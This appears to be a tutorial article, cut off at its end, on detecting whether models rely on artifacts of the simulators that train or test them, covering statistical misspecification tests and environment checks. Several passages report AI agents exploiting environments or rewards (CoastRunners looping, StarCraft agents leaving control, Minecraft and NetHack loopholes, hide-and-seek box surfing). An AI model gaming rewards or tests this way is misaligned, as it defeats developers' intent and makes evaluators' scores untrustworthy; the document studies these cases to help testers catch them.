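# Detecting when an AI system relies on artifacts of its simulator

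## What it means for a model to rely on a simulator's artifacts

A simulator is any program or model that produces the data, environment or responses used to train or test an AI system. Examples include a program that computes how far a ball flies when thrown at a given angle, and a language model that plays the customer to train a sales chatbot. The target is whatever the simulator stands for, which in these examples is real throws and real customers. Simulators are cheap, fast and safe, and whoever runs one usually knows the right answer to every case it generates, which is rarely true of real-world cases.

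No simulator matches its target in every respect, and some mismatches leave regularities in its output that the target lacks. These regularities are the simulator's artifacts. For example, simulations of dark matter represent the matter as particles of equal mass, and the mass of one particle rises with the overall density of matter, which cosmologists want neural networks to infer. If every simulated catalogue leaves out clumps below the same number of particles, the mass of the lightest clump reveals the density. Matter in the real sky is not divided into such particles. Shao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Robust field-level inference of cosmological parameters with dark matter halos*, noticed this leak and withheld the clumps' masses from the network that was to infer the density.

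A model relies on an artifact if changing the artifact alone changes what the model outputs or does. This is a form of shortcut learning, which also occurs without simulators. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists medical models that depended on hospital identifiers and image classifiers that depended on photographers' tags. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a shortcut by splitting the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but it carries none during deployment. A predictor that relies on the spurious feature has learned a shortcut.

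The broader term "domain shift" covers any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on, as when a vision system trained on rendered sunny streets is used in real rain. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) treats shortcuts as one kind of distribution shift. A single input is out of distribution if the training distribution would be very unlikely to produce it, as with a snow-covered road sign for that vision system.

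Reliance on artifacts matters in three settings. The first is inference from data, where scientists train a network on simulated measurements and apply it to real ones. A network that relies on artifacts may then give wrong estimates. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (2026) documents a network that was trained on one galaxy simulation and fails on another.

The second setting is agent training. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores an agent's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever behavior led to high scores. Barber and Denain, in an industry survey for the research group Epoch AI, describe an RL environment as the actions available to the model and the surroundings that determine their effects. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In one of their examples, the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb's website. An agent can learn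 habits that work only in the simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated robots that took shortcuts by sliding along walls that would stop a real robot.

The third setting is the evaluation of agents, where the simulator is the test itself. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes sandboxed evaluations, which run an agent's actions in an isolated environment so that evaluators can study them without exposing real systems. For instance, an evaluator might ask a model to break into a mock server on an isolated machine. If the model behaves well only because of some feature peculiar to the test, it may make no mistakes during the test, but the evaluator will still draw a false conclusion about how it would behave in real use.

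### Simulation-based inference

Many of the tests for such problems come from the first setting, and in particular from simulation-based inference. A simulator runs from causes to effects: it takes an angle and returns a distance. Scientists usually want to go the other way. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain how with a ball that someone always throws with the same force. The angle is the parameter, θ, and the distance is the data, x. A variable tailwind and some measurement error make the same angle yield different distances, so one measured distance cannot settle the angle. It supports a probability distribution over angles, which statisticians call the posterior. Bayes' rule gives it:

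p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the prior, the plausibility of each angle before the measurement, and p(x | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the measured distance given that angle. For a ball that landed at 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there, while a throw at an angle in between goes farther.

When a simulator is too complicated for its likelihood to be computed, researchers can still run it. They draw many angles from the prior, run the simulator on each, and train a neural network on the resulting pairs (1,000 in this example) to turn a distance into a distribution over angles. They then give the network the real measurement. Training minimises the average of −log q(θ | x), where q is the network's distribution. This average is low when the network puts high probability on the angle that produced each simulated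 distance. Because training uses no real data, the network approximates the simulator's posterior.

This goes wrong when the simulator is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can produce data like the target's. In the ball example, a gust carries a real throw farther than any simulated one. Deistler and colleagues warn that the network can then behave erratically and return a spurious posterior instead of a very uncertain one. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes the same danger for storm surges, where a network given a rare Category 5 storm may confidently infer parameters that underestimate the peak, a "silent failure". Calculating the posterior exactly does not solve the problem. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) explains that, as data accumulate, the exact posterior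 concentrates on whichever parameter setting brings the simulator statistically closest to the real process. That setting may have no physical meaning, so a narrow posterior is poor evidence that the simulator is right.

A simulator can also be wrong without being misspecified. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that adds a constant offset to the quantity of interest. Suppose the true value is 10, real measurements scatter around 10, and the offset is 2. With its parameter set to 8, the simulator reproduces the real data perfectly, so it is not misspecified by the standard definition. The posterior concentrates around 8, and more measurements only make it narrower. Finding the error requires cases whose true value is known by other means.

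### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who distrust a simulator often run together three claims:

1. The simulator differs from the target.
2. The model's output depends on the difference.
3. The dependence produces a wrong answer or an invalid conclusion.

Evidence for the first claim comes from comparing simulated data with real data, and requires no trained model. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025), for example, defines the simulation-to-reality gap as a divergence between the distribution of real observations and that of the simulator's output. This divergence doesn't measure how the gap affects a particular network. To test the second claim, an investigator intervenes on one property of the input or environment, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the output changes. This requires the model but no real data. Testing the third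 claim requires correct answers or observed behaviour from the target itself.

Shao and colleagues' experiments show that the first claim can hold without the expected trouble. The simulation codes they used solve the same equations of gravity by different numerical methods, and produce different numbers of dark-matter clumps in slightly different places. A network trained on clump positions and speeds from a code called Gadget inferred the density of matter with an average error of 5.6% on held-out Gadget catalogues, and did about as well on catalogues from five other gravity codes. When the researchers added two properties that depend heavily on each clump's dense centre, the error on held-out Gadget catalogues fell to 2.7%, but the network failed on the other codes. They suspect that the codes disagree most about the centres, which is plausible, though the failure alone does not identify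 the property responsible. Because the other codes are also simulators, the experiment does not show how well either network would work on observations of the real sky.

Dependence on an artifact need not produce wrong answers. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse a yes-or-no label with two binary cues. In one case, a stable cue agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere, while a spurious cue agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in another. The predictor with the lowest training error gives an output between −1 and 1, whose sign is its answer. When the stable cue points to yes, switching the spurious cue from yes to no lowers the output from 0.94 to 0.45. The output therefore depends on the spurious cue, but its sign always follows the stable one. When the spurious correlation reverses, the predictor's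 answers remain 90% accurate, but its confidence becomes less reliable and its loss (half the squared error) rises from about 0.15 to 0.28. This matters to someone who acts on the confidence, but not to someone who needs only the answer.

### A worked example with two cues

The answers also fail with slightly different numbers. Suppose yes and no labels are equally common. A genuine cue agrees with the label 80% of the time in both the simulator and the target. An artifact agrees 95% of the time in the simulator but 50% in the target. The two cues are independent given the label.

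The best classifier on simulated data multiplies the odds from each cue. The genuine cue gives odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1, for its answer, and the artifact gives 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. When both indicate yes, the combined odds are 4 × 19 = 76 to 1, a confidence of 76/77, or about 98.7%. When they conflict, the odds are 19/4 = 4.75 to 1 for the artifact's answer, a confidence of 82.6%. The classifier therefore always gives the artifact's answer. It scores 95% on simulated data and 50% on the target, where a classifier that used only the genuine cue would score 80%.

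The cues agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the simulator, they agree in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of cases and are both right in 76%. In the target, they agree in 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 50% of cases and are both right in 40%, so when the cues agree there, the classifier is right 0.40/0.50 = 80% of the time.

| | Classifier's confidence | Share of simulated cases | Right in simulator | Share of target cases | Right on target |
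|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 98.7% | 77% | 98.7% | 50% | 80% |
| Cues conflict | 82.6% | 23% | 82.6% | 50% | 20% |

On the target the classifier's average confidence is about 91%, against an accuracy of 50%.

Intervening on one cue at a time exposes the reliance directly. When both cues point to yes, the odds for yes are 76:1. Changing only the artifact lowers them to 4:19, so the model answers no with 82.6% confidence. If only the genuine cue changes instead, the model still answers yes, with 82.6% confidence.

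Trained networks behave similarly. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) coloured images of handwritten digits red or green. The colour agreed with a binary label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The digit itself predicted the label 75% of the time in all three. A network trained in the standard way on the coloured images scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network given only greyscale images scored about 73% in training and test alike.

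### Why held-out data from the same simulator do not help

Machine learning models are usually checked by scoring them on data set aside from training. This catches a model that has memorised its training cases but not one that relies on an artifact, because the held-out cases contain the artifact at the same rate. In the two-cue example, the artifact-following classifier scores 95% on the held-out cases and the genuine-cue classifier scores 80%, so choosing by held-out score selects the classifier that fails outside the simulator.

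More simulated data would not show whether the 95% cue is an artifact. If the cue were not an artifact and agreed with the label 95% of the time in the target as well, the simulated data would be identical, and so would every statistic computed from them. Yet the same classifier would score 95% on the target instead of 50%. Telling the two cases apart requires real data, another simulator, or knowledge of how the simulator works. Calibration tests, which compare stated confidence with how often the classifier is right, have the same limit when they use simulated cases, and this classifier passes them perfectly. Screening the target for strange inputs would not help either, because all four combinations of the cues occur in the simulator, so no single target case is out of distribution.

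Someone who already suspects the artifact can learn more from the simulated data by checking which cue the classifier follows in the 23% of cases where the cues conflict. Some datasets contain no such cases. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot policies whose training data pair each instruction with its own irrelevant visual cue. An evaluation that keeps those pairs cannot distinguish a policy that follows the instruction from one that follows the cue. The researchers therefore paired the instruction for one task with the cue for another and counted how often the robot attempted the cue's task. A tester can build these mismatched cases only if they already know which cue to switch.

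## Listing a simulator's artifacts and testing whether they suffice to solve the task

Before any model is trained, a tester can look for such cues by listing how the simulator's output might differ from the target. The tester can search the simulator's code, its task templates and its scoring program. Each entry should name the feature, describe how the target differs, and note whether the model will receive the feature, either directly or through something correlated with it. Six kinds of artifact are worth checking for. Several of the cases below come from *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection by Dharna, Lu and colleagues of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers.

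1. Numerical artifacts come from the approximations a program uses. A physics engine advances time in small steps, and an object that moves 30 centimetres per step can skip over a 10-centimetre wall without touching it. Limited resolution causes similar trouble in cosmological codes. If the simulator is itself a neural network, its prediction errors matter in the same way. One agent, trained inside a network's imitation of the video game Doom, learned to move so that the monsters' fireballs never formed, which the real game does not allow.
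2. Omitted processes are parts of the target that nobody simulated or scored. A controller trained to hold the plasma steady in a fusion reactor did so with magnetic coils intended for another purpose. Its training had taken no account of the mechanical strain on the machine, and the reactor's physicists asked the developers not to use that strategy again.
3. Selection and labelling rules determine which cases enter the data and with what answers. CV-Bench, an image benchmark, includes questions about which object is closer to the camera. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involved them, and a bookcase in none of 42.
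4. Format and interface cues arise where the model connects to the simulated world. A stock phrase that opens every simulated customer's first message is one example. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control of their army. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them.
5. Faults in resets or logging make the record of an episode differ from what happened. An agent in the game Minecraft learned to click on a recipe and close its inventory before the ingredients were in place. The item then appeared in the inventory, where the agent could not use it, but the reward function counted it as obtained.
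6. Gaps between the reward and the intended task let an agent score well while doing something else. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

### Checking every transition

An invariant is a statement that is always true of the target, such as "a shop's stock never falls below zero." A transition is one step of a simulation, made up of the state before, the action, and the state after. The tester writes each invariant as a short function of the transition and runs it on every step. The function should read the simulator's full internal state, because the agent's observations may not include the fault. When a check fails, the tester saves the random seed and the actions so far so that they can replay the episode. In Minecraft, a check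 that every crafted item uses up its ingredients would catch the unusable item.

Conservation laws need more care, because numerical error breaks them slightly at almost every step. Suppose a program simulates a bouncing ball by the simplest method. At each step of length Δt, it adds vΔt to the height h and subtracts gΔt from the upward velocity v, using the old value of v for both. The ball's energy per kilogram is E = v²/2 + gh, which should stay constant in flight. After one step it is:

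(v − gΔt)²/2 + g(h + vΔt) = E + g²Δt²/2

Each step therefore adds g²Δt²/2. With a step of 0.01 seconds, this is 0.0048 joules per kilogram, and a check that tolerates errors of up to 0.01 would pass every transition. But ten seconds contain 1,000 steps, which add 4.8 joules per kilogram. If the bounces themselves lose no energy, the ball then rises about half a metre higher than it did at the start, and an agent rewarded for height could learn simply to wait. The tester should also check the total over a whole episode. Halving the step halves this total, which shows that the error is numerical.

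Invariant checks detect only what is impossible in the target. They miss the boat in the lagoon, which breaks no rule of its game, and the book close to the camera, which is also possible.

### Running policies with predictable scores

The tester writes a few simple policies (rules for choosing actions) by hand, predicts what each should score, and runs them on several hundred episodes.

| Scripted policy | Expected result | Likely fault if it scores well |
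|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Fails any task that requires action | The starting state already satisfies the grader |
| Act at random | Scores at chance | The task is too easy, or the grader accepts wrong answers |
| Take the largest immediate reward | Collects some points but does not finish | The reward pays for something other than the task |
| Do something plainly bad, such as leaving the arena | Fails | The interface or grader rewards an escape |

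The prediction needs a margin for luck. On 400 questions with four options each, random guessing gets 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7. A score of 130 is about 3.5 standard deviations above that average and needs an explanation. In StarCraft, a script that marched every unit out of the controlled area would have revealed the problem before anyone trained an agent. The researchers saw the rewards rising and thought training was going well until they looked at the behaviour. Testers of coding agents can do the same with tasks whose instructions contradict their tests, since an agent can pass those tests only by ignoring the instructions.

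### Faults that appear only after long training

A hand-written policy is unlikely to trigger a fault that takes a long and precise sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning can find such faults, as *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) showed. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite.

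In early versions the arena had no boundary, and Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers enclosed the arena and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside it. The agents then developed the kinds of strategies the designers wanted. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps far away.

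Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. By 380 million games, however, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the fort. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort. Hiders also learned to get a ramp through the arena's outer wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. The technology site Packt Hub lists another exploit in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves upward.

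An invariant check could have flagged the surfing the first time it happened. The rule would be that an agent can push itself along only while standing on something it is not holding. But someone would have had to think of that rule, and the surfing surprised the designers. A list of artifacts has the same weakness, since it covers only what its author thought of. The episode counts are also a reason to run the checks throughout training, because a trial of a million games beforehand could easily have missed the fault.

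The fact that weaker agents haven't exploited an artifact is poor evidence that stronger ones won't. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained an agent on the dungeon game NetHack, with a reward based partly on a language model's judgement of progress. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random. When a neighbouring monster happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole.

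### Training a model on the artifact alone

Many artifacts, like the books in CV-Bench, are statistical and break no rule in any single case. An artifact-only baseline measures how well such a feature predicts the answer. The tester removes everything from the input except the suspected artifact, trains a fresh model on what remains, and compares its score on held-out cases with that of the best constant answer. In the earlier two-cue example, the artifact alone scores 95%, and the best constant answer scores 50%. The held-out cases can come from the same simulator, because the baseline tests the simulator's data, not a model's reliance on the artifact. A high score does not show that the feature is an artifact, since the genuine cue alone also beats chance.

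This method became well known in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test cases correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

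The workers' writing habits revealed the labels. They often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, and neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she was not taking money for them, and the neutral hypothesis was that she was selling them to provide for her family.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model given only the hypothesis scored higher than always guessing the most common label. A program had generated one of the ten from templates, making it the closest to a simulator's output. On that dataset, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for guessing the most common label and 80.6% for the best published result, which came from a model that used both sentences.

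*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar giveaways in data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar giveaways.

Brown and colleagues apply the idea to benchmarks of questions about images and videos. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a language model on the text of four parts without any images, score it on the fifth, and repeat until they have scored every question. They then subtract the same model's score without this training, to isolate what it learned from the benchmark. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos with questions generated from templates, the training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half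 of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". On CV-Bench, the score rose from 47.3 to 60.3.

By contrast, the training barely changed the score on MMMU, a benchmark that requires specialist knowledge, from 34.2 to 33.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o could still answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, but probably by using general knowledge rather than patterns in the benchmark. A low score does not prove that a benchmark has no such patterns, since a stronger model might find some that the trained model missed.

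Sometimes arithmetic can replace the training. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) showed models a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and asked for the scale. There were three equally frequent versions, in which the ruler's markings gave the true scale, half of it or double it. Answers had to be within 10%, so no single answer could be right for two versions. If nothing else in the video reveals the version, a model that ignores the ruler can therefore score at most one third. In general, the limit is the share of the most common version. All three models they tested scored at or near zero, because each tended to give round numbers that matched no version. A score below the limit is therefore not evidence that a model reads the ruler.

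### Whether a model has learned an artifact it could exploit

A high baseline score shows that a model could exploit the artifact, but a given model may not have learned to. Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence of exploitation by dividing the SNLI test set into cases their hypothesis-only classifier got right and cases it got wrong. The best of three models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The gap is some evidence for this, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

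Changing the premise is a more direct test. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took cases that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. If a model trained on both sentences relied only on the hypothesis, its answer would stay the same. They tested one type of model on two datasets and found that it did use the premise, even against a strong signal from the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the experiment to more tasks and datasets, and found that some models did rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

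Training on a simulator's output can teach a model to answer from the simulator's artifacts. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them. The model had therefore learned patterns that make the video largely unnecessary. To measure how much the model still relies on these patterns when it has the video, a tester would have to change the video and keep the question the same.

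## Testing whether real data fall outside what the simulator produces

The checks so far need only the simulator and its output. The next ones compare simulated data with real data from the target, which need not be labeled. When a network does badly on real data, the fault may lie in its training rather than in the simulator. A tester should rule this out first by running the network on simulated cases with known parameters.

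### Checking the network on simulated data

Simulation-based calibration checks one parameter at a time. The tester draws a parameter from the prior, runs the simulator once with it, and gives the output to the network. They then draw, say, 99 samples from the network's posterior and count how many lie below the true parameter. Over many simulated cases, every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common. The counts cluster near 0 and 99 if the posteriors are too narrow, because the true value often lies outside the range of the samples, and cluster in the middle if the posteriors are too broad.

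Coverage tests check all the parameters together. For each simulated case, the tester finds the smallest region that holds, for example, 90% of the network's posterior probability. These regions should contain the true parameters 90% of the time. In 200 cases, that means 180 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2. A count of 165 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that average, so the network is overconfident. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues) found that every algorithm it benchmarked could produce overconfident posteriors, and that combining several networks made the posteriors more reliable.

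Deistler and colleagues describe what each test misses. Simulation-based calibration can overlook wrong correlations between parameters, and coverage tests cannot show which parameter is at fault. Because both average over many cases, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Both also pass a network that ignores its input and always returns the prior, since the true parameters were drawn from the prior. The tester should therefore also check that the posteriors lie close to the true values. Local coverage tests look for miscalibration at a single observation, but they need many more simulations, and some rely on an additional network that may also be wrong.

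A network can pass all of these tests and still fail on the target, like the artifact-following classifier in the two-cue example. Inference networks can also return spurious posteriors on unfamiliar data. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method of drawing samples from a posterior. Once MCMC has converged, it gives the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the simulator, even if the simulator is wrong.

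*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with a simulator of how quickly people make simple choices. On 100 simulated data sets, the posteriors from a trained network and from MCMC matched almost perfectly, with a median distance of 0.25. Replacing 10% of the reaction times with very slow responses, as if people's minds had wandered, raised the distance to 0.55, and replacing them with fast guesses raised it to 2.66. Calibration tests on the simulator's own output could not have revealed these increases.

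In a posterior predictive check, the tester draws parameters from the network's posterior, runs the simulator with each, and compares the results with the real observation. A poor match points to misspecification or too little training data. A good match is weaker evidence, because the check depends on a posterior that may be wrong. Deistler and colleagues note that a posterior concentrated entirely on the best-fitting parameters could pass perfectly, even though it expresses no uncertainty.

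### Comparing one observation with the simulated data

The tester can also compare the real and simulated data directly, without the network. Deistler and colleagues recommend starting with a prior predictive check. The tester draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator, plots histograms of the output's main features, and sees whether the real observation falls within them. The gust-blown throw from the earlier example would fail this check.

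Histograms of separate features can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, so the tester next fits a density model to the simulated data. This model estimates how probable each possible observation is. The tester computes the density of the real observation and ranks it among the densities of held-out simulated ones. If only 3 of 999 simulated observations have a density as low as the real one's, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. This is the probability of a rank this low or lower if the real observation came from the simulator. The tester can run both the histogram and density checks before anyone trains an inference network.

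In the two-cue example, neither comparing histograms of each cue nor looking for individual out-of-distribution cases would help. Each cue is "yes" half the time in both the simulator and the target, and every combination of cues in the target also occurs in the simulator. But the cues agree in 77% of simulated cases and only 50% of target cases, and a tester can detect this difference with a few hundred unlabelled target cases.

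### Comparing many observations at once

A two-sample test tests the null hypothesis that two samples come from the same distribution. One such test trains a classifier to tell real cases from simulated ones and scores it on held-out cases. For text, the classifier can be a language model. With equal numbers of real and simulated cases, the classifier should be right half the time if the null hypothesis is true. In the two-cue example, the best strategy is to call a case simulated when its cues agree and real when they conflict, which is right 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 63.5% of the time. On 200 held-out cases, that is an average of 127 correct answers, while guessing would average 100 with a standard deviation of 7.1.

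A weak classifier may score at chance even when real and simulated samples differ, and a strong one may tell them apart by a trivial difference, such as the number of decimal places in a file, which the model under test may never receive. Real and simulated data should go through the same processing before the comparison.

PQMass, which Lemos and colleagues devised to assess generative models, divides the space of possible observations into regions and counts how many cases from each sample fall in each. To form the regions, the tester picks a set of points as centres and assigns every observation to the nearest one. For two samples of equal size, with dᵢ real and rᵢ simulated cases in region i, the statistic is:

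χ² = Σ (dᵢ − rᵢ)² / (dᵢ + rᵢ)

Under the null hypothesis, the PQMass statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are regions. The mean of this distribution equals its degrees of freedom, and its variance is twice that. With 50 regions, the statistic should therefore average 49, with a standard deviation of √98 ≈ 9.9, and exceed 66 only about 5% of the time. A value far below 49 is also suspicious, and may mean that the same cases are in both samples.

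In the two-cue example, suppose the tester has 200 cases of each kind, and they match the expected proportions exactly. The regions are the four combinations of cues.

| Genuine cue, artifact | Simulated cases | Target cases | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 77 | 50 | 5.74 |
| No, no | 77 | 50 | 5.74 |
| Yes, no | 23 | 50 | 9.99 |
| No, yes | 23 | 50 | 9.99 |

The total is about 31.5. With four regions, the statistic should average 3 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the chance of a value this high is less than one in a million.

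The chi-squared approximation is poor when regions contain only a few cases. Bayer and Spergel (2026), in *Beyond χ²*, use a permutation test instead. They pool the two samples, then repeatedly shuffle the labels that mark which sample each case came from and recompute the statistic to see how large it gets by chance. In an experiment on cells, they kept cells that had received the same treatment together when shuffling, because such cells are not independent. Frames from one video or steps from one episode should be kept together for the same reason.

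A third test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a measure of similarity between observations called a kernel, κ. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are independent simulated observations and y and y′ are independent real ones, then:

MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(x, y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between groups. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. A simple kernel for the two cues gives 1 when two cases match on both cues and 0 otherwise. Two simulated cases then match with probability 0.323, two target cases with probability 0.250, and a simulated and a target case with probability 0.250, so MMD² = 0.323 + 0.250 − 2 × 0.250 = 0.073. In finite samples, the estimate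 is rarely zero even when the distributions are the same, so this test also needs permutation or repeated simulation to show what values to expect in that case.

No test is best for every kind of difference. Bayer and Spergel took two samples of 100 points, with nine measurements per point, and altered one sample in four ways. A test of the means was the most sensitive to a shift in the average. A test of each point's distance from the centre was the most sensitive to a narrowing of the spread. Both largely missed a change that moved points towards the axes while keeping them about as far from the centre. PQMass detected all four changes but was not always the most sensitive.

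Simple tests can also outperform more general ones. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) compares tests on samples of 50,000 points in 20 dimensions. An average of one-dimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which look for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected a shift in the means about nine times smaller than the smallest MMD could detect, and took less than a third of the time. But one-dimensional tests would find no difference in the two-cue example. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) therefore combines one-dimensional tests of each quantity with PQMass on all of them together.

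Two-sample tests can also reject a perfect simulator because of the prior. Someone who always throws at about 40 degrees produces distances that vary less than those simulated from a wide range of angles. With enough throws, any of these tests will detect the difference, even though the simulator could reproduce the throws if given the right angles. Schmitt and colleagues count this as misspecification because they treat the prior as part of the model. To judge the simulator alone, a tester can infer the angles from the real throws, simulate new throws from those angles, and compare again. But this uses the real data twice, which makes a good match easier to achieve.

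### Testing summaries that a network has learned

Images and long time series have too many dimensions for a direct comparison to work well with few cases. Inference networks usually have a first part, the summary network, that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and a second part that turns these into a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues run their test on the summaries. During training, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

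average of −log q(θ | s(x)) + γ × MMD²(summaries, standard Gaussian)

Here s(x) is the summary of observation x, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, which makes unusual observations easier to recognise. After training, the tester computes the MMD between the summaries of the real data and those of a large simulated sample. The tester then repeatedly draws simulated samples containing as many data sets as the real sample, and computes the MMD for each. If the MMD for the real data is higher than 95% of the simulated values, the test rejects the simulator at the 5% level.

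In one experiment, the simulator placed cancer cells and surrounding cells on a plane. The summaries came from four features experts had chosen, such as the number of cancer cells. The "real" data also included cell death in the tumour's core, which the simulator did not model. When cell death affected 75% of the cells at risk, the test detected it essentially every time.

The number of summaries the network computes affects which faults the test can detect. Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to infer the two coordinates of a cloud's centre from 100 points. With two summaries, the test detected a wrong prior but missed both a change in the cloud's spread and added noise. Two numbers are enough to locate the centre, so training didn't require the summaries to record anything else. With four summaries, the test detected all three faults. But under the wrong spread or noise, the errors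 in the estimated centre were also larger with four summaries, because the extra summaries that exposed these faults also let them affect the estimate.

*BayesFlow 2* recommends at least two summaries per parameter, or even four. Kühmichel and colleagues also recommend checking whether summaries of the real data look typical among the simulated ones before trusting the posterior. Besides MMD, they suggest the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the average, accounting for the spread and correlation of the summaries.

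Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, compared three detectors on two simulators, one of an animal population and one of a quantity that drifts randomly around a fixed level. For each simulator, they trained a network on 1,000 simulated data sets, using four summary statistics. They then generated 1,000 test data sets. Half were clean, drawn from the correct simulator, and half were contaminated with some data from a different parameter setting. A detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random contaminated data set as more suspicious than a random clean one.

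The best detector fitted a simple mixture of two Gaussians to the simulated summaries and flagged data whose summaries had low density under it. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) came second. The third detector measured the distance between the network's posterior and the true parameters. It did worst, even though it used the true parameters, which a tester would not have for real data. In a separate experiment, contaminating 10% of the population data raised the network's average error from 2.16 to 7.86, and contaminating 20% raised it to 11.2. Both experiments used artificial contamination, so the ranking of the detectors might differ for other faults.

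### Local and global tests

A single score shows that the data differ but not where. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, therefore test for many specific distortions. Each distortion i, such as a bump at a certain place in a signal, defines an alternative simulator Hᵢ that adds the bump to the original simulator's output. A neural network learns to estimate how much better the alternative explains an observation x than the original, H₀:

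tᵢ(x) = −2 ln [p(x | H₀) / p(x | Hᵢ)]

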